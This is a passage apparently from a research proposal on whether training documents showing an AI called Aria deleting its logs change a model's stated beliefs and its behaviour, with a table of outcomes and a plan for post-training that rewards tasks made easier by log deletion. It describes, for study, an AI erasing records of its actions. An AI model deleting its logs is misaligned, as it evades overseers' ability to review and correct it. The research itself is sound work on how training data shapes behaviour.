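| Fewer "yes" answers, same number of deletions | The model learned a fact that doesn't guide its behaviour |
| More "yes" answers, same number of deletions | The model stored the association, but only as a claim |
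| More "yes" answers and more deletions | The association affects both belief and behaviour |
| No change in either | The denials had no effect, or the training was too weak |

The documents in which Aria deletes its logs would show which of the two explanations in the last row is right.

Researchers should run two versions of post-training. One would be ordinary training to be helpful, which might erase any effect of the documents. The other would reward the model for finishing tasks that are easier if it deletes the logs, and researchers should count deletions throughout this version. Khursheed and colleagues would have missed the delay in harmful answers if they had measured only at the end, because it was clear at step 60 and mostly gone by step 120.
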